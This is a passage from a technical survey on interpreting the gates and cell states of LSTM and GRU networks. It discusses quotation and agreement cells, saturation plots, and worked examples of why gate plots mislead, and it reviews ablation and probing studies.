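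With the forget and output gates open, the two hidden values add up to 0 if there has been no colon and to at least 0.96 if there has. Their difference indicates whether there has been a dash in the same way. Later layers can therefore recover whether each symbol has occurred. But the second cell holds 0 both when neither symbol has occurred and when both have, so someone plotting that cell alone would struggle to name what it tracks.

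Two facts that the network must forget at different times are hard to store in the same cell, because a single forget gate multiplies both, but facts with the same lifetime can share a cell without this problem.

### Quotation, line-length and indentation cells

Karpathy and his co-authors wanted to know whether cells like the quotation switch, which are easy to build by hand, also arise when a network learns from real text. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to read one character at a time and predict the next. The texts were Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and the source code of the Linux kernel, with about 6.2 million characters. The networks had one to three layers, and the largest had roughly 1.3 million parameters. Training passed error signals back through at most 100 characters.

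Karpathy and colleagues took their best LSTM for each text and printed passages with each character coloured by the value of tanh(c) for one cell. The colours show the cell's stored value before the output gate acts on it, not a gate's activation.

One cell tracked the position within a line. Its value was high at the start, fell slowly with each character and returned to its starting level after a newline. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on code, some cells switched on inside the condition of an if statement or inside comments and strings, and one cell's value increased with indentation.

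The coloured text doesn't show how the line-length cell works. If nothing new is written, a forget gate of 0.98 would reduce a value of 1 to 0.24 over 70 characters, about the length of a line in the novel. A forget gate of 1 with a small negative candidate at each character would produce a similar decline. Recording the gates and the candidate would distinguish these two mechanisms.

The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although error signals could travel back only 100 characters in training. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised. This is plausible because the gates use the same weights at every step and have no built-in limit at 100. It also agrees with Fan and colleagues' later finding that short examples can teach gates to preserve a memory over longer ones. To keep half its value for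 230 steps without rewriting it, a cell needs an average forget gate of about 0.997.

Separate evidence showed that the networks used long-range information. Karpathy and colleagues compared them with a statistical model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The best recurrent network predicted both texts better than this model, with a test loss of 1.077 against 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.84 against 0.889 on the kernel code. The LSTM was much better at predicting the ends of lines in the novel. In the code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the matching opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew at distances up to 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

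These results concern whole networks, so they don't show that the displayed cells were responsible for them. Karpathy and colleagues chose the cells as examples, without giving a selection rule or saying how many they inspected. They did not measure how often the quotation cell was wrong across the test text, or remove or change any cells to see whether predictions got worse. The plots are good evidence that such cells exist, since a chance match through a 230-character quotation is unlikely, but they don't show how typical the cells are. Li, He and colleagues (2018) cite the same work in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* for the point that most cells are hard to interpret.

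One remedy for hand-picked examples is to search a large dataset for similar patterns. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for doing this. A user selects a stretch of text to test a hypothesis about what some hidden values track, and the tool finds other passages where those values behave in the same way. If the user selects a quotation and most of the matches are not quotations, the values probably don't track quotations.

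### How saturated trained gates are

The saturation plots in the 2015 study cover all the gates in a layer, so they don't depend on a choice of examples. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues called the cells with these gates nearly perfect integrators, meaning that they add new material without losing the old. But 0.9 is a loose threshold for this, since a gate that stays just above it still erases almost everything within 100 steps. They found no cell whose forget gate was almost always below 0.1, and no output gate that was always open or always closed.

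Many gates in the second and third layers were often close to 0 or 1, but gates in the first layer rarely were, so their dots were near the origin. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference in all their models and could not explain it. The first layer of their GRU also made little use of its previous hidden state.

*Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) reports the same pattern in a radio-signal classifier, a two-layer LSTM reading 128 samples of one signal. In its saturation plots, all three kinds of gate in the first layer were again near the origin. Many of that layer's cells followed changes in the signal's amplitude and phase. First layers may mostly describe recent input for later layers to store, which would not require long memories, but neither study tested this.

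Li and colleagues ran 10,000 German-English sentence pairs through a translation model and plotted every forget and input gate value in the first layer of the decoder, the part that produces the translation. The values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Even at "wrong", an important word in its sentence, the input gate's average over the layer was below 0.5. Li and colleagues concluded that most LSTM gates are ambiguous, neither open nor closed. Since they plotted only a first layer, their result may be another case of the pattern Karpathy and colleagues found.

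Saturation plots can also be used to compare training methods. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) plots GRUs trained with and without guidance on which inputs to attend to. The guided networks had more gates along the axes, so a typical gate was saturated only some of the time, and nearly always on the same side. For small networks, one plot can show more detail. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) shows the gates of a small GRU at several sentence lengths together, and uses plots of hidden values to suggest what to study more closely.

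### Gates in speech

Speech suits the third kind of plot because it divides into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) averaged all 256 forget gates of an LSTM that turned descriptions of text into speech. The average peaked at the boundaries between phonemes and fell steadily within each phoneme, so the cells kept more of their old contents at the boundaries, which is the opposite of a reset. Wu and King pointed out that the network did not need to discover the boundaries because its input features already marked them.

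Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks only to reproduce recorded speech, without phoneme labels. They averaged the activations of each kind of gate over its 32 units and marked a phoneme boundary wherever the average rose most sharply, provided the rise exceeded a threshold. They scored the results with the R-value, which is 100 for perfect boundaries and penalises marking too many.

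| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Clustering of the sound, no network | 81.61 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

The forget gate clearly carries information about phoneme boundaries, while the output gate predicts them no better than regular spacing does. But the clustering method, which groups similar neighbouring stretches of sound, beats every LSTM gate. Sound changes at phoneme boundaries, so anything computed from it is likely to change there too. Wang and colleagues reported each method's score at its best threshold, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

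Stored values can be as informative as gates. In *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016) picked 50 units at random from each layer and recorded their values over 500 utterances. Most LSTM cell values were near 0, but some were so large that the researchers cut the plot off at -10 and 10. The GRU's values clustered near -1 and 1. Because the researchers chose units at random, these results describe the whole layer, unlike a display of the most striking cells.

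Tang and colleagues also inserted a burst of noise into the speech and plotted how much each cell's value changed. Some LSTM cells were still affected near the end of the utterance, while the effect in the GRU lasted only a few frames. The LSTM's longer memory therefore also preserved the effects of unwanted input.

### Snow, soil and bond yields

In river models, researchers can compare the cells with physical quantities. Snow can lie for months before it melts into a river, so a good forecast needs a memory of earlier weather. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) gives snow accumulation and melt as a reason to use LSTMs, because these processes are slow compared with rainfall.

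*NeuralHydrology* (2019) compares the cells of a trained river model with conditions such as snow and soil moisture. Some cells correlated fairly strongly with these conditions, and one followed the snow closely enough to examine individually. The network was trained to predict river discharge from weather observations, and snow was not a target. This makes the snow cell more interesting than one Wu and King found in their speech network, which had a correlation of 0.9 with a sound feature the network was learning to produce. In both studies, though, the researchers searched many cells for a high correlation, and some cells would correlate with a slow seasonal quantity such as snow by chance.

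Nunes, Gerding and colleagues (2020), in *Long short-term memory networks and laglasso for bond yield forecasting*, recorded the gates and both states of LSTMs that forecast ten-year bond yields. Units switched on and off over time, and different units were active at different levels of yield. Nunes and colleagues then looked for economic and market variables that could explain the recorded signals.

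### Forget gates in recent language models

Recent language models with forget gates often show a similar difference between early and late layers. In *GatedFWA*, Liu, Bai and Bouganis (2025) added forget gates to a transformer whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens (words or pieces of words). Gate values were spread widely in the lowest layers, with many in the low and middle range, but peaked sharply near 1 in deeper layers. A six-layer model and a twelve-layer version that could also access information outside the window both showed this pattern. Liu and colleagues interpret it as early layers filtering out local noise and later layers preserving what remains.

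The exact position of the peak matters more than its sharpness. Over the 512-token window used in the language-modelling experiments, a forget gate held at 0.99 leaves 0.6 per cent of an item's weight, while one held at 0.999 leaves 60 per cent.

Half-lives, the number of steps a stored value takes to fall by half, make such differences visible. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), the mean decay factor rises with depth from 0.915 to 0.949. The direction is the same as in GatedFWA, but the half-life grows only from about 8 tokens to 13, so even the deepest layer forgets quickly.

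A single layer can develop a range of memory lengths. The model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) has 15 identically built heads in one layer. After training, six of them had timescales of 1 to 3 tokens and the other nine had timescales of 5 to 322. *Forgetting Transformer* shows a similar contrast between two heads, one attending only to nearby tokens and the other to the whole context.

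*GateSight* (2026) calculates half-lives from the average logarithm of the decay, which avoids the error of averaging the gate values themselves. Within a layer, heads with longer half-lives tended to write less at each step, with a rank correlation of -0.66. Chrono initialisation starts LSTM cells with the same combination of longer half-lives and smaller writes.

Models with one gate per head can also look very different from models with one gate per channel, where a channel is a single coordinate of the head's memory. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares them on copying long sequences. In Gated DeltaNet, which has one gate per head, half-lives were over a billion tokens, and setting the gates to exactly 1 left accuracy unchanged to three decimal places. In KDA, a related design with one gate per channel, 43.7 per cent of channels had half-lives of less than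 one token, and every head contained some of these channels. On average, about 72 of the 128 channels in a head held information for a long time, a split that a single number per head could not have shown.

*DASC* (2026) maps how long each part of the memory lasts in three large language models, Qwen3-Next, Kimi-Linear and Kimi-K3, using only their weights. In the two Kimi models, channels within the same head can differ widely. The maps are meant to help people save storage by dropping short-lived channels, but *DASC* cautions that they do not show those channels are unimportant, and it separately tests the effect of leaving them out.

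## What a gate plot cannot show

A gate plot leaves out the candidate values, the cell state and what the rest of the network does with a cell's output. Anyone who uses the plot to infer what the network remembers has to make assumptions about these parts. The usual assumptions fail in some cases that can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

### An open forget gate and an unreadable value

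Suppose a cell stores a value, and for the next 50 steps its input gate is closed and its forget gate stays at 0.99. On an axis from 0 to 1, the forget gate looks fully open, but the cell ends with only 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, of the value it stored.

Now suppose the input gate is at 0.5 and the candidate at 0.9, so the cell also adds 0.45 at every step. The plot of the forget gate is the same, but the state is very different:

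```
from the original value:   0.99^50 * 1.0                  =  0.61
from the additions:        0.45 * (1 - 0.99^50) / 0.01    = 17.77
cell state:                                                 18.38
```

The original value now makes up 3 per cent of the total. If the cell had stored 0 instead of 1.0, it would now hold 17.77. In 32-bit arithmetic the tanh of both states is exactly 1, so the rest of the network receives the same number either way.

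When the tanh of the cell state is stuck at 1, the hidden value equals the output gate, which depends on the current input and the previous hidden state. An ordinary recurrent unit does the same calculation. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris accordingly say that such a cell loses its ability to memorise and behaves like a neuron in a plain recurrent network.

The cell state still contains the difference. If the cell subtracts 0.45 at each of the next 33 steps, with the forget gate still at 0.99, the two states fall to 0.49 and 0.06. The tanh then gives 0.45 and 0.06, which later layers can easily distinguish. Whether the network can recover the original value therefore depends on what the cell adds afterwards.

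Karpathy and colleagues blurred this distinction when they described their nearly perfect integrators as cells that remember their values for very long periods. An integrator holds a running total, so it preserves a particular value only if little is added to it afterward.

You can check for this problem by also saving the input gates and candidates and calculating how much of the current cell state c comes from the value of interest. The slope of the tanh, 1 - tanh²(c), gives the fraction of a small difference in c that reaches the output gate. It is 0.70 when c is 0.61 and less than 10^-15 when c is 18.38.

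### Averages that hide a reset

A mean forget gate of 0.9 can come from a cell that leaks steadily or from one that holds its contents for nine steps and then resets. Averaging the logarithms of the gate values instead doesn't fully solve the problem. The table compares a steady gate with one that is at 0.999 for nine steps and 0.001 on the tenth.

| | Resetting gate | Steady gate |
|---|---|---|
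| Mean gate value | 0.899 | 0.9 |
| Timescale from the mean | 9.4 steps | 9.5 steps |
| Timescale from the mean logarithm | 1.4 steps | 9.5 steps |
| Left after nine steps | 99% | 39% |
| Left after ten steps | 0.1% | 35% |

A timescale of 1.4 steps also poorly describes a cell that keeps nearly everything for nine steps and then drops it, because no single number describes both the holding and the reset.

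Language models seem to reset in this way at the ends of sentences. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), Chien, Zhang and Honey gave a trained LSTM passages with different beginnings and identical continuations, and measured how long each unit's activation continued to differ. When a comma and "and" separated the two parts, some units still differed many words later. When a full stop separated them, most units immediately lost nearly all trace of the beginning. The researchers did not measure the gates, so we can only infer that the forget gates caused the reset. If they did, averaging their values over a whole novel would mix the long stretches inside sentences with the sharp drops between them.

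Averaging over cells causes a similar problem. The mean forget gate is 0.5 both in a layer where half the gates stay at 1 and half at 0, and in a layer where every gate stays at 0.5. After ten steps, half the cells in the first layer still hold everything, while every cell in the second has lost 99.9 per cent. It is safer to multiply each cell's forget gates from the step where the network reads an item to the step where the item is needed, and then look at the distribution of the products across cells. These products still describe only part of the update, which is why Fan and colleagues did not treat the mean forget gate as conclusive evidence of whether their LSTM had preserved its state.

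### The amount kept and the thing kept

Two cells can have the same gate values at every step and store opposite values. For example, both might write at the first step, with an input gate of 1, and then hold, with forget gates of 1 and input gates of 0. The stored values will be opposite if the first cell's candidate was 0.8 and the second's was -0.8.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the forget gate as controlling what to forget. This is reasonable for a whole layer, because each cell has its own gate and the network can clear some cells while keeping others. But the plot identifies the cleared cells only by number. If the gate of cell 212 drops at a comma, the network may have discarded the length of a clause, the grammatical number of its subject or something that has no name.

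A comparison of the cell's state with the text has to include passages where rival explanations predict different values. Suppose a cell is high inside quotation marks. It might be tracking the marks or responding to words common in dialogue, such as "I" and "you". In a novel, quoted book titles contain few of these words, and first-person narration contains many of them outside quotation marks. If the cell is high for the titles and low for the narration, the marks are the better explanation.

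### A stored value that nothing uses

Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its hidden values. One cell holds 1.0 with an output gate of 0.9, so its hidden value is 0.69, and the other cells' contributions to the sum add up to 0. If the cell's weight in the output layer is 5, the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. If the weight is 0.01, the probability is 0.502. The cell's gates are the same in both cases, but its memory has almost no effect on the answer when the weight is 0.01.

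A cell with a small output weight can still affect the answer through other cells, because its hidden value feeds every gate and candidate at the next step. A check of the weights therefore has to include the recurrent ones. Even a large weight may have no effect if another cell cancels its contribution.

*Persistence pays off* (Salton and Kelleher, 2018) takes the opposite view, that a network holds on to information because it is important. Its language model stored all earlier hidden states and gave the output layer their unweighted average along with the current hidden state. Information the gates held for several steps would appear in several hidden states and so count several times in the average. The model matched or beat the best single models on the Penn Treebank with fewer parameters.

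The good result doesn't show that persistence measures importance. In an average over 100 steps, a cell that holds a constant 0.5 contributes 0.5, although it carries no information about the text. A cell that marks the subject of a sentence with a value of 0.76 for four steps contributes only 0.03. The output layer can learn to cancel the constant and amplify the small contribution. The average may therefore help because it keeps a trace of old information, whether or not the information held longest matters most. Important information can also fail to last long enough. Salton and Kelleher give the example of a subject that fades from an LSTM before the verb arrives.

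### Memory that bypasses the forget gate

A cell can also remember with its forget gate shut. Consider this one:

```
f_t = 0,   i_t = 1,   o_t = 1
g_t = tanh(3 h_(t-1))
```

An LSTM cell can retain information even when its forget gate is always 0, erasing the old state at every step. For example, suppose the state of such a cell follows c_t = tanh(3 tanh(c_(t-1))). Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.88, then 0.97, and settles at 0.98. Starting from -0.5, it settles at -0.98. The cell keeps the sign of its starting value indefinitely because the candidate is computed from the previous hidden state, which has the same sign, and is then written into the cell. A timescale calculated from the forget gate would be zero.

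The network can also use the hidden state to replace what the forget gate removes. With a forget gate of 0.9, a stored value of 1 falls to 0.005 in 50 steps if nothing is added. If the network adds 0.1 at every step, the value stays at 1.

Zegers and Van hamme (2018), in *Memory Time Span in LSTMs for Multi-Speaker Source Separation*, tested how much this matters in practice. They trained LSTMs to separate the voices of two people talking at once, and multiplied every forget gate by a constant below 1 so that no cell could hold anything for longer than a chosen time. In one version, they removed the connections from the previous hidden state to the input gates and candidate values, so the network could not directly write old information back into the cells. In another, they also removed its connections to the forget and output gates, leaving the leaky cell state as the only memory.

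Performance depended on the leak in much the same way in all three versions. It improved as the cells' timescale grew, and fell steeply when the timescale dropped below about 100 milliseconds. Zegers and Van hamme concluded that the bypass played a limited role. The evidence is fairly strong for this task because they trained the networks with the leak, so training would have reinforced any rewriting that helped. The networks without the recurrent connections did somewhat worse overall, but they also had up to a third fewer parameters.

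Removing connections from a trained network is a less reliable test than training one without them. Zegers and Van hamme found that a network trained normally and then stripped of all memory separated voices 2 decibels less well than one trained without memory from the start. Some of the damage in such a test comes from running the network in a condition it was not trained for.

Mahto and colleagues derived their timescale formula by explicitly assuming that no further input arrives and that the hidden state affects neither the forget gate nor the candidate. Their finding that most cells have timescales below ten steps therefore describes only what the cells keep directly, not what the network retains through the hidden state.

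They also measured memory without using gates, by altering a word and tracking how long the cell state stayed different, which includes the effect of anything the cells rewrite. In the ordinary network trained on the Penn Treebank, the difference faded more slowly in the first layer than in the second, so later layers do not always remember longer. In the one trained on WikiText-2, it faded more slowly in the second layer.

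### A forecast signal spread across 32 gates

These problems leave open whether gate values contain useful information that people are simply reading in the wrong way. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, tested this for one precisely defined quantity. Suppose someone forecasts tomorrow's temperature, then reads today's thermometer and revises the forecast. The revision scale, written R_t below, is the typical size of that revision given everything known before the reading:

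```
D_t = forecast of x_(t+1) after seeing x_t  -  forecast of x_(t+1) before seeing x_t
R_t = square root of the expected value of D_t², given x_1 ... x_(t-1)
```

R_t² is also the expected reduction in squared forecast error from seeing x_t, so when it is large, the next observation is worth waiting for.

In earlier work, Foo and Chang had suggested a rule of thumb, f_t ≈ R_t / R_(t-1), that would give R_t with no extra work wherever someone has already trained a gated network to forecast. Taken literally, the rule fails whenever R_t rises, because a forget gate can't exceed 1. They therefore used rank correlation, which measures only whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

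They used simulated series, for which they could calculate the true R_t. In the simplest kind, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise, so R_t is constant. In the other two kinds, a hidden state switches back and forth, setting the average level of the series in one and the strength of the link between successive values in the other.

Foo and Chang used LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of 32 units and trained each network to predict the next value on 800 sequences of 150 values. They fixed the overall strength of the recurrent weights at one of three levels, giving 18 combinations of series, network and strength. On the two useful kinds of series, the correlation with R_t ranged from -0.13 to 0.22 for the average gate and from -0.04 to 0.07 for the ratio in the rule of thumb. The networks' squared forecast errors were 57 to 64 per cent of the variance of the series, so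 poor training doesn't explain the weak correlations.

Foo and Chang then examined four of the networks more closely. They looked for the best single gate, and also fitted a probe, a linear regression that predicted R_t from all 32 gate values. They fitted the probe on half the test sequences and scored it on the other half.

| What the hidden state sets | Network | Average gate | Best single gate, ignoring sign | Probe on all 32 gates |
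|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | LSTM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Level | GRU | -0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Link between values | LSTM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Link between values | GRU | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The probe succeeded in every case. It can recover a signal that is lost when the gates are averaged. For example, if one gate is 0.5 + 0.3s and another is 0.5 - 0.3s, their average is always 0.5, but their difference is 0.6s, which determines the signal s. In Foo and Chang's networks, individual gates had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.20, while the average gate had standard deviations of only 0.01 to 0.04.

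In the single-gate column, even the correlation of 0.03 had a p-value below 0.001, because there were about 50,000 data points. Someone relying on p-values would have reported a "revision cell" in all four networks, but only one had a gate with a sizeable correlation.

For the LSTM in the first row, the probe put the moments in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it explained only 47 per cent of the variance in R_t, so it was much less accurate about the size of R_t. Fitting the probe also required the true values of R_t, which are available in a simulation but not in the real series where someone would want to estimate them. All the information the probe used was in the 32 plotted lines, but nobody could have found the right 32 weights by looking at them.

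The probe also does not show that the network uses R_t. The gates are functions of the input and the hidden state, and a regression on enough functions of a series may recover many of the series' properties. Foo and Chang did not report the same probe on untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from learning to forecast.

### Comparing architectures by their most striking cells

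Pictures of single cells are even weaker evidence when used to compare designs. The paper that introduced the Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM carries out the cell update, showed activations of individual cells to compare the design's memory with that of other networks. Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, objected that such a picture helps identify a particular feature but is not an argument about memory in general, because it depends entirely on which feature the chosen cell captures. In any architecture, a cell that tracks quotations will appear to have a longer memory than one that tracks word endings. If one network has 5 cells with long memories and another has 200, the best picture from each may look the same.

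Madsen instead compared a GRU, an LSTM and a Nested LSTM on the same task, predicting a whole word from the preceding text and the letters typed so far. For a given prediction, Madsen used gradients to measure how sensitive the correct word's score was to each earlier character, and coloured the text to show this. When "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU suggested it after one letter, while the other two needed at least four.

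When the LSTM had to predict "schools" from its first letter, characters from almost the entire sentence affected the score, but the suggested words were wrong and had little to do with that context. Madsen concluded that this LSTM could retain information over long distances without using it well.

These coloured passages are also hand-picked examples, and Madsen warned that the findings might not carry over to other data or settings. A count over the test set is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cell. The GRU and the LSTM had almost the same overall accuracy, at 52.0 and 51.4 per cent. When Madsen split the predictions by the number of letters already typed, the GRU did better with few letters, where earlier words matter most, and the LSTM did better with many.

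### What gate plots are still good for

Gate plots are most reliable for ruling things out, because a nearly closed forget gate supports a firmer conclusion than an open one. If a forget gate falls to 0.01, at most 1 per cent of the cell's earlier contents can remain in it directly, whatever the other gates do. If the network still remembers something from before that step, the information must have been in another cell or come back through the hidden state.

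Gate plots can also confirm that a design choice worked as intended. Mahto and colleagues assigned timescales to the cells of their network and plotted the forget gates across a test sentence. Cells with a timescale of about 362 steps had gates near 1 at every word, and the cells with short timescales in the first layer had lower values.

For a network that nobody designed this way, gate plots can narrow down where to look. A step where the forget gate closes and the input gate opens is a likely place for a cell to replace its contents, and a long sequence may have only a few such steps. A researcher can then test each one, for example by changing the input at that step.

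Gate plots are more convincing alongside a direct measurement of the state, such as the one Fan and colleagues made for their LSTM. They also tracked the gate values and the hidden state's movement while training two GRUs. In the run that learned the task, the update gate came to keep more of the old state at filler symbols than at informative ones, and the hidden state's movement at fillers dropped sharply at about the time accuracy on long sequences rose. In the run that failed, the gate values for the two kinds of symbol never clearly separated, and the hidden state's movement grew at both.

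The gates and the state both suggest that the successful network learned to ignore fillers. But Fan and colleagues plotted only one run of each kind and did not test this explanation by altering the gates.

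## Testing one cell by removing it or changing its context

Researchers usually test whether a network uses a cell by ablation, which means removing part of the network or fixing its value, most often at zero. They can also leave the network intact and change its input text. Much of what they know about single LSTM cells comes from one language model, which one group studied by ablation in 2019 and another by changing the text in 2020.

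### Turning a trace into a test

A gate trace can help in choosing which cell to test. If a cell's forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0 from the subject of a sentence to the verb, the cell may be storing whether the subject is singular or plural, so that the network can choose between "greets" and "greet". If so, removing the cell should produce more wrong verb forms when the verb is far from its subject, and have little effect on other predictions.

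The same trace would also fit a cell that holds the number of the first noun, and a short trace would fit one that holds the number of the latest noun. In "The boy greets", all three explanations give the same answer. A useful test needs sentences in which they differ:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb if the cell holds the first noun's number | Verb if it holds the latest noun's number |
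|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | singular | singular | singular |
| The boy near the cars | singular | singular | plural |
| Near the cars, the boy | singular | plural | singular |

The ablation also needs a comparison with removing random units, because removing any part of a network may do some damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports such a comparison for large language models. Removing the 0.5 per cent of units most closely linked to agreement had an average effect of 5.34 per cent on a grammar benchmark, against 0.97 per cent for the same number of random units. With 5 per cent of units removed, the figures were 15.17 and 12.72 per cent, so most of the 15.17 per cent effect came from removing so many units.

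### Two cells for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, applied ablation to a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, without training it specifically on agreement. The network has two LSTM layers of 650 cells each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Lakretz and colleagues call the cells units and number them from 1 to 1,300, with the second layer starting at 651.

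They built sentences from fixed patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network scored a point when it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They then fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn and repeated the tests. Two units, both in the second layer, stood out for their effect on accuracy. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

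| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
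| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowered it only for singular ones. Removing any other unit did not consistently lower accuracy in the hard conditions to about chance. With 600 sentences per condition, luck can explain drops of a few points but not of 33 or 44, even though a search through 1,300 units will always find some that look important by luck.

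The choice of sentences affected which units the search could find. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent. Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so a search using only that set would have missed it.

Without unit 776, the network did much worse on "The boys near the cars", even though the plural second noun and the higher frequency of plural verb forms in English should both have helped.

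### The gate schedule that the task requires

After finding the two units, Lakretz and colleagues worked out what the gates of such a cell would have to do, and compared this with the recorded values. For the singular unit, the schedule is:

- **At the subject**, the forget gate closes to clear old contents. The input gate opens if the subject is singular, and the candidate supplies the value to store.
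- **Between the subject and the verb**, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so that a noun such as "cars" can't overwrite the stored value.
- **Just before the verb**, the output gate opens, because the network predicts the verb one step ahead.

Both units followed this schedule closely, with the plural unit writing for plural subjects instead. Their only departure was that the input gate stayed partly open for a step after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", where the second noun sets the number.

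The weights leading out of the two units are also consistent with this. Unit 988 stores a singular subject as a value below -1, and its weights to singular verb forms have the opposite sign from its weights to plural ones. In an example with made-up weights, a state of -1 and a fully open output gate give a hidden value of -0.76. A weight of -2 to "greets" then adds 1.52 to that word's score, and a weight of 2 to "greet" subtracts 1.52. Together, these changes make the ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" about 21 times what it would be without the unit.

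This is much stronger evidence than a gate plot alone. The ablation shows that the network depends on the units, the gates show how the units protect the value, and the output weights show where it goes. The evidence doesn't settle exactly what the units store, because the subject is the first noun in every constructed pattern. The units could be storing a value from the first noun, whether or not it is the subject, although these sentences do rule out the most recent noun.

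### A unit that follows the sentence's structure

The number units' gates need information about where the subject's phrase ends to close and open at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this information by fitting a regression that used all the hidden values to predict how many grammatical phrases were still open at each word. They chose the test words so that this number did not simply grow with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85 per cent of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in it.

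One of these, unit 1150, rises in value from the subject to the verb and drops straight afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Among all the recurrent weights that feed the forget gates of the two number units, those from unit 1150 are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the mean. Its weights to the input gates of the same units are 16 and 7 standard deviations below the mean. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way.

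The ablation evidence for the syntax units is weaker. Removing the whole group hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052. But removing unit 1150 alone did not have the consistent effect that removing a number unit did. Other units may supply the same signal. Lakretz and colleagues did not report a more direct test, which would be to make unit 1150 negative in the middle of "The boy near the cars" and see whether the number units then take their number from "cars".

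### A second, short-lived code for number

Removing a single unit never hurt the network on "The boys greet", which suggests that the network also stores number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues took out the two number units and trained a probe to read the subject's number from the remaining units at the moment the subject appeared. They then applied the same probe at later words, in sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

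The probe stayed fairly accurate until the word before the second noun. At the second noun it became systematically wrong, because the other units had switched to the new noun's grammatical number. A probe trained on either long-range unit stayed right throughout.

Ten second-layer units seem to contribute most to this short-range code. Removing all ten damaged performance on the easy sentences more than removing almost any of 1,000 random sets of ten did. The network therefore stores the same fact twice, across many units until the next noun and in two units until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the long-range units usually held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb. The short-range units may have had a larger combined effect on the output in those cases.

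In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already repaired an LSTM's memory instead of removing it. They used probes trained to detect grammatical number to adjust the network's internal values during difficult sentences, and its accuracy on agreement rose substantially.

### Predicting a new failure

An account of how a network works should also predict mistakes that nobody has looked for. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested one such prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the network has to remember "boys" for "know" and, while doing so, remember "father" for "watches". If only two units can carry number past another noun, and they are already storing the number of the outer subject, agreement on the inner verb should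 fail.

They tested this on an Italian network of the same design, after confirming that it also had a few specialised units for number and that the finding extended to grammatical gender. The network handled the outer verb, but its accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed above chance.

The result supports the two-unit account because the inner verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is, so if distance were the only limit, the network would make more errors on the outer verb. However, a rule that gave every verb the number of the first noun would also fail on the inner verb.

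Transformers can also use specialised parts for agreement, but they don't need a cell to hold the subject's number until the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit in the language model pythia-1b in which one attention head carries the number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Separate neurons at that position promote or suppress singular and plural forms.

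### Replacing the context instead of the cell

Ablation finds cells that matter for a chosen task, so it misses cells that matter only for tasks nobody has thought of. Chien and colleagues studied the same English network without choosing a task. As described earlier, they compared passages with different beginnings and identical continuations. For their main test, they split 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* at a comma followed by "and", then replaced each first part with 30 random passages from elsewhere in the novel.

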